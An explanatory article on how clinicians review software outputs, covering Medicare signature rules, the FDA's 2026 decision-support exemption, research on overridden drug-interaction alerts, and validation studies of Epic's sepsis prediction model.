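# How clinicians review algorithmic alerts, triage advice and AI-drafted notes

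## What it means for a clinician to review and sign

Hospitals and clinics use software to warn staff of drug interactions and infections, to rank patients by urgency, and to draft notes and letters. In most of these uses, a clinician, usually a doctor or nurse, sees the output, decides what to do with it and is responsible for the result. Hospitals, insurers and regulators rely on this check, whether it takes several minutes or about a second.

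On an ordinary evening in an emergency department, a nurse enters a new patient's complaint and vital signs. The triage software proposes level 3 on a five-level scale of urgency, and he confirms it. Later, a warning appears that another patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. He clicks "acknowledge" and goes to her bed. A doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and a warning appears that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. She knows this and has already planned a blood test for it, so she picks "will monitor" from a list of reasons and prescribes the drug anyway. Before going home, she reads most of a note drafted by an ambient scribe (software that records a consultation and drafts a clinical note from it) and signs it.

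Record systems differ, but they store roughly the following for each of the four clicks. When the nurse confirms the triage level, the system stores the level, his name and the time, but not whether he would have picked level 3 without the software. The acknowledgement shows which nurse received the warning and when, but not whether he agreed with it. When the doctor dismisses the drug alert, the system keeps the warning, her reason and, because a prescription is an order, her signature on that order. Signing the note makes the draft part of the patient's medical record under her name. Many systems also log which screens a user opened and for how long, but no log can show how much the user took in.

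A sign-off is a clinician's recorded acceptance of an output, whether by acknowledging an alert, confirming a triage level or signing a note. It makes the clinician answerable for that output. An override is a decision to proceed despite a warning, as the doctor did when she dismissed the drug alert. An override may be right or wrong, and hers was probably right.

### The four outcomes of a review

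The software's output may be right or wrong, and the clinician may accept it or reject it.

| | The clinician accepts it | The clinician rejects or corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| The output is right | Right output accepted: a nurse acts on a true sepsis warning | Right output rejected: a doctor dismisses a drug alert that should have changed the prescription |
| The output is wrong | Wrong output accepted: a doctor signs a note with a wrong dose in it | Wrong output caught: a nurse raises a triage level that the software had set too low |

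An output should count as right only if it is right for the particular patient. The warfarin warning was pharmacologically correct, but it gave the doctor no reason to change her plan, so her override counts as catching a wrong output.

A hospital can count overrides and acceptances with a database query, but to learn whether each one was correct, somebody has to go back to the case and judge the output. Suppose 100 drug alerts appear in a week and 10 of them ought to change a prescription. A careful doctor heeds those 10 and overrides the other 90. A careless doctor who overrides 90 at random has the same 90% override rate, but heeds on average only one of the 10 alerts that matter. A high acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. If 5 of 100 drafted notes contain a serious error, a doctor who corrects those five and signs the rest unchanged accepts 95% of the drafts, and so does a doctor who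 rewords five sound notes and signs all five bad ones.

In symbols, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects (the catch rate), and *r* the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Then:

rejection rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

In the drug example, *e* is 0.9. The careful doctor has *c* = 1 and *r* = 0, and the careless doctor has *c* = *r* = 0.9. The formula gives an override rate of 0.9 for both. Prescribers override most drug alerts, but we can't tell from the override rate alone whether they review them well.

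Two measures describe the software's performance before a clinician reviews its output. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have, or go on to have, the condition. If 50 patients develop sepsis in a month and the software flags 400 patients, including 40 of those 50, its sensitivity is 80% and its PPV is 10%. Nine in ten warnings are therefore for patients without sepsis. The software produces no warning for the other 10 patients with sepsis, so staff cannot find them by reviewing warnings more carefully and have to notice them unprompted.

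Reviewers can become prone to either kind of mistake. Alert fatigue is a fall in appropriate responses to alerts caused by receiving too many of them, and it leads staff to reject correct outputs. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), divides the resulting errors into two types in its guidance for software makers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Errors of commission occur when the user follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission occur when the user fails to act because no prompt came. The 10 unflagged sepsis patients are at risk from errors of omission. The FDA adds that urgency makes automation bias worse, because the user has no time to consider anything else.

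### What a reviewer needs in order to catch an error

To catch a wrong output, a clinician needs information that does not come from the software. A triage nurse can see that a patient is grey and short of breath, whatever the typed vital signs suggest. A doctor checking a drafted note can compare it with her memory of the consultation, though that memory fades over a long shift. An explanation from the software helps less. If a sepsis tool shows that a fast heart rate triggered its warning, the nurse can judge whether the inference makes sense, but he has to take the patient's pulse to find out whether somebody mistyped the heart rate.

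Reviewing a note or an alert takes time and skill. A doctor with a full waiting room may not have the minutes needed to compare a long note with what the patient said. A junior doctor who does not know how two drugs interact can read the warning carefully and still be unable to tell whether it applies to the patient.

Authority is easier to overlook. A nurse may correctly judge that a score understates how much care a patient needs, but the patient doesn't benefit if the nurse has no authority to change the score or bring in more help.

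If one of these conditions is missing, the review is likely to be nominal, meaning that it is recorded as done but could not, or did not, change the outcome. A single record rarely reveals this, because a doctor who reads every line of a draft and finds nothing wrong leaves the same signature as one who scrolls to the bottom. To tell them apart, someone has to examine many cases, including some with errors.

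### Why institutions rely on the signature

To take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, US hospitals must collect signatures whether or not software was involved. The Code of Federal Regulations' *42 CFR 482.24* (2015) requires the person responsible for providing or evaluating a service to authenticate the entry in the medical record, with a date and time. The practitioner who gave an order, or another who is responsible for the patient's care, must authenticate it promptly, a rule restated in *Order Authentication Requirements* (2025) by Noridian, a Medicare claims contractor.

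Payment also depends on the signature. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, may deny a claim if the entries behind it lack a proper one. CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) defines a handwritten signature as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". This definition is broad, and a doctor can take on an obligation for a note without knowing much about what is in it.

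CMS says it requires signatures when reviewing claims to satisfy specific legal requirements and to resolve doubts about whether a document is authentic. Neither purpose depends on how closely the signer read the document. A doctor who forgot to sign a note cannot sign it late, but she can send an attestation, a signed statement that the signer did, saw or checked what a record says. CMS may consider an attestation regardless of its date, unless a rule required the signature before some event. It does not accept attestations for orders. An attestation written months later can therefore make up for a missing signature, though not for a check that nobody made at the time.

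When a human scribe writes the note, the physician's signature affirms that it "adequately documents the care provided", according to *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements* by Noridian, a Medicare contractor. The scribe need not sign. CGS (2012), another contractor, held the physician "ultimately accountable for the documentation". CMS took the same approach to AI in a July 2025 update, which requires clinicians to sign records that AI or dictation software has transcribed, according to *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* (2025), a notice from LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people. Hospitals had one person write notes and another sign them long before this. At the University of Toledo, for instance, the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, countersigns every note by a resident, a doctor still in training.

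These rules all concern payment and record-keeping. A malpractice suit depends on whether the clinician's care fell below the standard of a competent colleague and so harmed the patient. A signature does not decide that, but signed records are evidence. The override on the antibiotic order shows that the warning reached the doctor, and her stated reason, "will monitor", helps her defense if she did monitor but otherwise hurts it. It is hard to blame the scribe software alone for a wrong dose in a note she signed, although a patient may also sue the hospital or the software's maker.

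The signature also appeals to hospitals because it attaches a licensed and usually insured person to each output at almost no cost. A licensing board can discipline a doctor but not a program.

### The FDA's test for exempting decision-support software

Federal device law also relies on the clinician's review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's oversight of devices. The FDA's current interpretation of that exemption is in its guidance of 29 January 2026, which made a minor correction to the 6 January version. The guidance is not binding, but it shows which software the FDA intends to treat as exempt.

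To escape device status the software must meet four criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, for instance lab results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
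- Its maker intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

For software to meet the requirement of independent review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language the intended users and patients, the inputs, and how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this requirement because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review.

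The criteria apply differently to the tools used that evening in the emergency department. Drug-interaction notices can be exempt if the prescriber can review their basis, and the FDA suggests that such alerts link directly to a current, trusted source. Sepsis alarms are devices, as are programs that analyse hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to alert staff to a deteriorating patient and programs that indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. The time horizon alone can determine whether the FDA enforces device rules. The agency does not intend to enforce them on a certain tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from a few ordinary measurements, but the same tool falls under FDA oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

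A program does not qualify for the exemption just because the clinician has time to review its advice. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram to a clinician who has enough time and training to assess the evidence. The program still counts as a device because the clinician cannot tell which inputs it used, whether the validation data resemble her patients, or which variables led to the recommendation.

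The 2026 revision loosened the 2022 version. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) notes that urgency used to count against software under the criterion on recommendations but now matters mainly for independent review. It also describes the transparency requirement as softer, since a summary is enough if it lets the intended user understand the basis of the recommendation. The agency now tolerates software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. It made these changes without seeking public comment, which Mondaq's *A Busy Day In The (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes as unusual for revisions of that size.

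Of the conditions for catching an error, the test covers time, skill and only part of the information. The maker must supply the basis of the recommendation, but a clinician who knows that basis perfectly may still lack any separate evidence about the patient. The test does not consider the clinician's authority to act or the number of alerts they receive in a day. It also concerns what the maker designs and intends. Some developers may need to run usability tests, but the exemption does not depend on anyone measuring whether clinicians in a working hospital carry out the review.

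Clinicians still have to respond to alerts from software that the FDA regulates as a medical device. It is sensible for the FDA to keep regulating the software that leaves people the least time to check it, but a nurse who receives a sepsis warning must still act under the same time pressure that led the agency to doubt that anyone could review the warning's basis.

The FDA's examples cover software that drafts text less clearly, and none of them is an ambient scribe. The closest is a program that turns a radiologist's own findings into a proposed summary for the radiologist to revise and finalise. The agency does not intend to regulate such a program as long as it does not analyse the image itself. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two newer products that do analyse the image, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. Both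 draft preliminary reports from chest X-rays for a doctor to review. The FDA has given both a designation that speeds development and review but does not clear them for sale.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices. Its discussion paper, which is not yet draft guidance, suggests rating risk on two axes, the device's clinical significance and its autonomy, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A product would presumably face less scrutiny under this approach if its maker promised that a clinician would review every output.

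Provider groups used the comment period to ask the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They have a point about performance across thousands of patients, which no single doctor can observe. But such a rule would not by itself change what Medicare takes a signature to mean, and doctors would still be responsible for the notes they sign.

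## Drug-prescribing alerts that are mostly overridden

The warfarin-antibiotic warning that the emergency doctor dismissed starts as a rule in a database of drug pairs. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes one such database, which served 36 primary care practices tied to two Harvard teaching hospitals and held about 5,000 active rules. Many of the rules came from commercial publishers. A local committee approved them and revised the set over the years to reduce false alarms.

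When a prescriber enters an order, the software compares the new drug with each of the patient's current medicines. If a pair matches a rule, the software responds according to the rule's severity level. At level 1, the interaction is life-threatening, and the prescriber must stop one of the drugs to proceed. At level 2, the interaction is likely to cause serious injury, and a window blocks the order until she cancels it or overrides the alert. At level 3, a notice appears on the screen without interrupting her.

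To override the alert, she has to pick a reason from a menu: she will monitor the patient as recommended, she will adjust the dose, the patient has already tolerated the combination, or no reasonable alternative exists. She can also pick "other" and type an explanation. The same window lets her order a follow-up blood test. Once she has picked a reason, the drug order goes through.

Prescribers in these practices overrode 14,966 of 24,849 alerts in three years, or 60.2%. In a sample of 496 overrides, they chose "other" from the menu of reasons 98 times and typed an explanation in only 18 of those cases. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a review of records from two Saudi hospitals, counted 4.4 million alerts, with 323 for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Staff overrode 95% of the alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%.

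### How often prescribers override alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts of all kinds, including warnings about allergies, doses and duplicate drugs. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, covers 44 studies of interaction alerts only. The average override rate was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

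*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and found a higher override rate of 90%, with an interval of 85% to 95%. An estimated 100% of the variation between studies (the I² statistic) reflected real differences rather than chance, so the studies were measuring very different situations. The narrow interval is for the average across those studies and gives a hospital little idea of what its own rate will be.

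The override rate also depends on what researchers count. Some count clicks in the alert window. Others search the patient's chart for a later change to the prescription, since a doctor may dismiss a warning and then lower the dose. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that had used both methods on the same alerts. Checking charts as well as clicks raised measured acceptance from 18% to 47% in one study, from 26% to 41% in another and from 40% to 66% in the third. Override rates based on clicks alone therefore exaggerate how often prescribers disregard the advice. The chart method probably understates it, because the doctor might have lowered the dose without any alert.

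### Whether the overrides were right

Researchers judge overrides after the fact by drawing a sample and writing criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and earlier studies. A pharmacist or physician then applies the criteria to the patients' charts, and a second reviewer often checks some of the cases. In the studies Poly and colleagues collected, reviewers agreed closely, with kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. Close agreement means the reviewers applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria can still be wrong.

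Slight and colleagues had an expert panel sort the 496 sampled overrides, largely by drug pair. The panel judged an override inappropriate if the pair raised the risk of certain serious harms. For example, the antidepressant fluoxetine and the migraine drug sumatriptan can together cause a dangerous excess of serotonin. The panel accepted the other 338 overrides (68.2%). A pharmacist then read those patients' charts to check whether the prescribers had done what they said they would, which meant ordering a clotting test within three weeks for warfarin and a test within three days for methotrexate.

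Of the 121 accepted overrides where the prescriber had picked "will monitor as recommended", only 43 (35.5%) led to the monitoring. Prescribers who said they would adjust the dose did so more often, in 21 of 35 cases. Of all 496 overrides, 214 (43%) passed both steps. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the rest of the network may have done better. But "will monitor" is the most common reason in the menu, and a hospital that treats it as evidence of monitoring would be wrong about most of these patients.

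Appropriateness varies a great deal by type of alert. The ranges below come from the studies in Poly and colleagues.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

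Prescribers seem to be right most of the time when they override allergy alerts. For interaction alerts, the share of overrides judged appropriate varies widely between studies, and some of that variation must come from the reviewers who judged them. The same review lists another outpatient analysis that covers the same three years as Slight's and reports the same override rate for interaction alerts, 60.2%. Its reviewers judged 12% of the interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 68.2% in Slight's. If both analyses drew on the same alerts, as the matching figures suggest, the difference comes from which overrides were sampled and the criteria used to judge them.

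Kidney alerts warn that a drug or dose is unsafe for a patient whose kidneys work poorly, and two studies found very different rates of appropriate overrides. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, staff overrode all 37,100 alerts to change a dose and all 5,095 alerts to avoid a drug, according to EHRIntelligence, a trade publication. Reviewers judged 90.5% of the dose overrides and 76.5% of the others appropriate, because most of the alerts should not have appeared. Only 12.5% of the dose alerts were appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode a smaller share of kidney alerts, 78.2%, but reviewers judged only 29.4% of the sampled overrides appropriate.

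Most of this research examines only overridden alerts, so it misses cases in which a doctor changes a sound prescription because of a mistaken alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* is an exception. Its reviewers read the records behind 382 alerts, including 182 that physicians had not overridden, and considered only 28 of the 382 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had deliberately chosen 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the share for all alerts is probably higher.

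### Harm after an override

Only five of the 23 studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues looked for adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine), and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of these events. In one intensive care study, reviewers counted 16.5 actual or potential adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment, the odds of such an event were about six times as high with inappropriate overrides.

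That is a large difference, but we can't infer from it how many injuries the prescribers could have prevented by heeding the alerts. Reviewers call an override inappropriate partly because the drug was dangerous for that patient, and patients in more danger have more adverse events whatever the prescriber does. Some of these patients may have had no better treatment available.

Controlled studies are a better guide to whether the alerts protect patients, but few exist. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found eight, seven of them randomised trials, with a total of 43,413 patients. Drug-interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers changed what they did, though the confidence interval only just excluded no effect. The odds of the adverse interactions that the alerts targeted were 14%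 lower, but the confidence interval ran from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. Deaths did not differ significantly. A useful benefit to patients is therefore still possible but has not been demonstrated.

*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US government, is more favourable. It links electronic ordering combined with medication decision support to fewer medication errors (moderate evidence) and fewer adverse drug events (weak evidence). The two reviews are compatible because the government review covers electronic ordering as well as decision support. Electronic ordering removes illegible handwriting and missing doses even if prescribers override every interaction alert.

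### Why the override rate cannot show alert fatigue

Hospitals and researchers commonly blame high override rates on alert fatigue. This explanation is plausible, but hardly anyone has measured the fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave an operational definition, a stated criterion for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy, which assumes without evidence that more alerts mean more fatigue. Ten of the 22 reviews reported override rates, and three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

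An override rate depends on the mix of alerts as well as on the person reading them. Suppose a doctor receives 100 alerts a month, 20 of which should change a prescription. She acts on 18 of those 20 and overrides the other 82 alerts, so her override rate is 82%. The hospital then adds 100 pointless alerts a month. She still acts on the same 18, but her override rate rises to 91% even though she is no less attentive.

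Suppose instead that the hospital removes 60 pointless alerts from the original 100, leaving 40, but the doctor has become careless and heeds only 12 of the 20 that matter. She overrides the other 28 alerts, so her override rate falls to 70%, and a manager watching that rate would think she had improved.

Ray and colleagues propose defining fatigue as a sustained, statistically significant fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other influences such as seasonal workload. In the second example, the doctor at first responds appropriately to 98 of 100 alerts, heeding 18 and rightly overriding 80. Later she responds appropriately to only 32 of 40, so her decline shows up as a drop from 98% to 80%. The baseline matters because a doctor who has always misjudged a certain drug interaction does so from lack of knowledge, not fatigue.

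The proposal has not yet been tested, as the paper acknowledges, and a hospital could raise its score by adding pointless alerts. A doctor who overrides everything without reading responds appropriately to 80 of the original 100 alerts. If the hospital adds 100 pointless ones, her score rises from 80% to 90%, or 180 of 200. A hospital would do better to track the share of important alerts that prescribers heed separately from the share of unimportant ones that they dismiss. Both approaches require reviewers to read charts repeatedly over months, which explains why most hospitals report the override rate instead.

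There is also some direct evidence that prescribers override alerts they have read and understood. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors could override certain interaction alerts only by contacting a pharmacist for that day's password. The pharmacist explained the reason for the warning before the doctor decided. Doctors still overrode 65.3% of these alerts. Reflexive clicking can't explain that figure, though some doctors may have decided before they called.

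Comparing types of alert can also help. Ray and colleagues argue that if doctors were dismissing alerts indiscriminately, they would override every type at a similar rate. In one outpatient study they cite, the rates varied widely, and interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. The doctors may have underestimated the danger of interactions. If so, cutting the number of interaction alerts would address the wrong problem, and stating the danger more clearly might work better.

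General practitioners describe several causes. *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (2025) brings together nine mostly interview-based studies, in which GPs complained of too many alerts, inaccurate alerts, interruptions while a patient was talking, and consultations too short to deal with the alerts. They also valued alerts as a safety net, and some doubted themselves after ignoring one.

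### What redesigned alerts have achieved

The usual alert is a window that interrupts the prescriber, and it works worse than the alternatives researchers have tried. Among studies that checked charts, Hussain and colleagues found that prescribers accepted 38.67% of the advice from interrupting windows and 61.57% of the advice delivered in other ways. Sorting alerts into severity tiers, one of the most common refinements, did not appear to raise acceptance, and neither did requiring a reason for each override or adding buttons for common corrections. The Harvard-affiliated practices used severity tiers and a pruned database and required reasons for overrides, but the prescribers who overrode alerts most still made a wrong decision in about a third of the sampled cases.

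Sending alerts to pharmacists, who then advised the prescriber, was the only change that seemed to help. The comparison included only 15 interventions that used interrupting windows and seven that did not, and pharmacists received the alerts in just four of those seven. Those four also dealt with matters such as antibiotic choice and kidney dosing, where prescribers may welcome advice more than they do on drug interactions. Much of the benefit probably arises because pharmacists can discard irrelevant warnings before calling the doctor, though this shifts the work of reviewing alerts to the pharmacist without removing it. The password system also involved pharmacists, but only after the alert had interrupted the doctor.

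Software can do some of this filtering if it uses more information about the patient or the ward. A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested an interaction checker that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. The units switched to it in random order, and the analysis covered 9,887 patients. After adjustment, staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations (interval 5% to 18%). The trial is the best evidence here that a more selective system can change what patients receive. However, only five of the units had interaction alerts beforehand, so in the other four the trial compared selective alerts with none.

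Allergy alerts may suit another kind of filter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses records that a patient has tolerated a drug to find allergy warnings that are probably false. The idea is sensible, and it matches one of the most common reasons prescribers give for overriding alerts. Because the study is retrospective, it cannot show whether prescribers would pay more attention to the remaining warnings.

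Hospitals can also look for individual alerts that have stopped working. The Mayo Clinic reviewed about 1,500 interrupting alerts from the first half of 2023, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies, and found that 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides, according to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. The most frequent, a reminder that nobody had verified a patient's medicines before admission, appeared 303,166 times and led to no action 99% of the time.

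Another of the 11 alerts warned of patients whose isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Its designers meant it for infection-control administrators, but a later change made it interrupt bedside nurses, many of whom thought this was outside their job. When the clinic ended universal masking in spring 2023, the number of these alerts jumped. The team found no fault in the software's logic and recommended sending the alert silently to the administrators. The team did not report what happened to override rates or patients afterwards.

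One hospital switched off common medication alerts on clinical grounds and measured the result. A member of the project wrote in BRINK News' *Thwarting 'Alert Fatigue' in Healthcare—and Elsewhere* that the team had reviewed 2.4 million alerts over three years and had reduced both the number of alerts and the frequency of overrides. The override rate falls almost automatically when a hospital removes the alerts that prescribers override most, so a lower rate is weak evidence that they read the remaining alerts more carefully.

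The main objection to removing alerts is that some patient will be harmed by a drug combination that the old system would have flagged. Hussain and colleagues note that safety concerns and pressure from patient-safety groups make it hard for hospitals to justify switching alerts off. The concern applies to the Dutch trial too, because its main outcome counted high-risk combinations and would not have registered an injury from a combination that the designers had left off the list. Co, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *The tradeoffs between safety and alert fatigue*, examined how hospitals' ordering systems handled both potentially fatal test orders and nuisance orders, which should not trigger a warning.

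Hospitals also keep alerts for the less respectable reason that doing so makes the hospital easier to defend after a patient is injured, though it may not make the hospital safer. If a committee has retired the alert, its minutes document that decision, but if the alert was on and a doctor overrode it along with dozens of others that day, the record shows her name and the reason she selected.

A high override rate alone does not justify retiring an alert. One of the Mayo Clinic's most overridden alerts concerned suicidal thoughts among inpatients. Staff took no action on 98% of its appearances, but they did act on 2,711 occasions in six months. Before switching off such an alert, a hospital should read a sample of those charts to see whether the alert prompted the action or the nurse was about to take it anyway.

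## The Epic sepsis model and the arithmetic of false alarms

A sepsis alert is based on an estimate of what will happen to a patient over the next hours or days. A nurse can't check that estimate the way a pharmacist can look up the rule behind a drug-interaction alert, and must examine the patient instead.

Many of these alerts come from a model sold by Epic Systems, whose hospital record software has a 56.9% market share by US hospital beds, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the sepsis model as perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

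### How a record becomes an alert

Every 15 minutes, the software computes a score from 0 to 100 using data from the patient's record, such as age, diagnoses, vital signs, lab results and medicines. The hospital chooses a threshold, and an alert appears when the score reaches it. A lower threshold finds more patients with sepsis but also sets off more false alarms. The score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A hospital can only learn how a threshold will perform by testing it on its own patients.

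Version 1, released in 2018, is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. The penalty shrinks the weights of inputs that contribute little. Epic fitted the weights to pooled data from three health care organisations and gave its customers the same weights.

Version 2, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Trees handle combinations of factors better than fixed weights do, such as by counting a fast heart rate for more in a patient with a fever than in one who has just had surgery. A hospital can also retrain version 2 on its own records. Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, did this with about 250,000 past encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays).

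By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 of the Epic sepsis model, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1. These figures come from Epic and appear in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

### What version 1 found at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reported the best-known test of version 1 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The test covered 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's academic medical center between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted sepsis in 2,552 of these hospitalizations, about 7%. With a threshold of 6, the software generated alerts in 6,971, or 18%.

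The Epic sepsis model's alerts flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. Of the 6,971 patients flagged in total, those 843 made up 12% (the positive predictive value), so a nurse would have had to see about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Even that ratio overstates the alert's usefulness, because clinicians gave most of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis timely antibiotics. Only 183 did not get them in time, or one for every 38 of the 6,971 patients flagged. The alert had the clearest chance of helping these 183, but it would have done so only if it came early enough and somebody acted on it.

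The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At Michigan it was 0.63, while Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis, but a hospital that wants early warning also needs to know the hour it began.

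Michigan's result was in line with those from other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, by researchers at the New York hospital group Northwell Health, pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results differed widely between hospitals. Staff might most want help in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, but version 1 did worse there, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

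### Alerts for patients already under treatment

A prediction is of little use if it comes after the doctor has started treatment. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations and evaluated version 1 of the Epic model in three ways. The first evaluation used every score up to discharge. The second left out scores from after a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and the third left out scores from after staff had first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a sign of poor circulation).

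| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before that point and before any order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does slightly worse than chance. In 84.8% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, staff had placed at least one of those orders before the patient met the criteria. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis could raise the score by prescribing them. Part of the drop may occur because a record contains less data early in a stay, but much of the model's apparent accuracy came from predictions made when a clinician already suspected sepsis.

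A nurse who receives such an alert goes to the bed, finds a colleague already treating the patient and clicks "acknowledge". The alert and the nurse's response are both correct, but the review cannot change the patient's care.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 encounters at Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four health systems had tuned the model on their own data. To compare them fairly, the researchers afterward set each system's threshold at the score that would flag 60% of the patients with sepsis.

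| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Evaluations per true case, four-hour horizon | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Median lead over clinicians, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and, at the same sensitivity, a PPV of 7% to 14%. Version 2's results also roughly match the AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests, which was not true of version 1.

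The threshold row shows the risk of copying another hospital's settings. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory could use 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan's alerts would have missed more patients with sepsis.

The researchers also checked whether the model identified sepsis before clinicians suspected it. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the patients whom the model correctly flagged, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. Mass General Brigham tested the model in silent mode, running it on live patients without showing staff its output. Dutta and colleagues found no loss of AUROC when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from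 before the first lactate order. Version 2 may therefore still depend on clinicians' suspicions for some of its accuracy, though far less than version 1 did.

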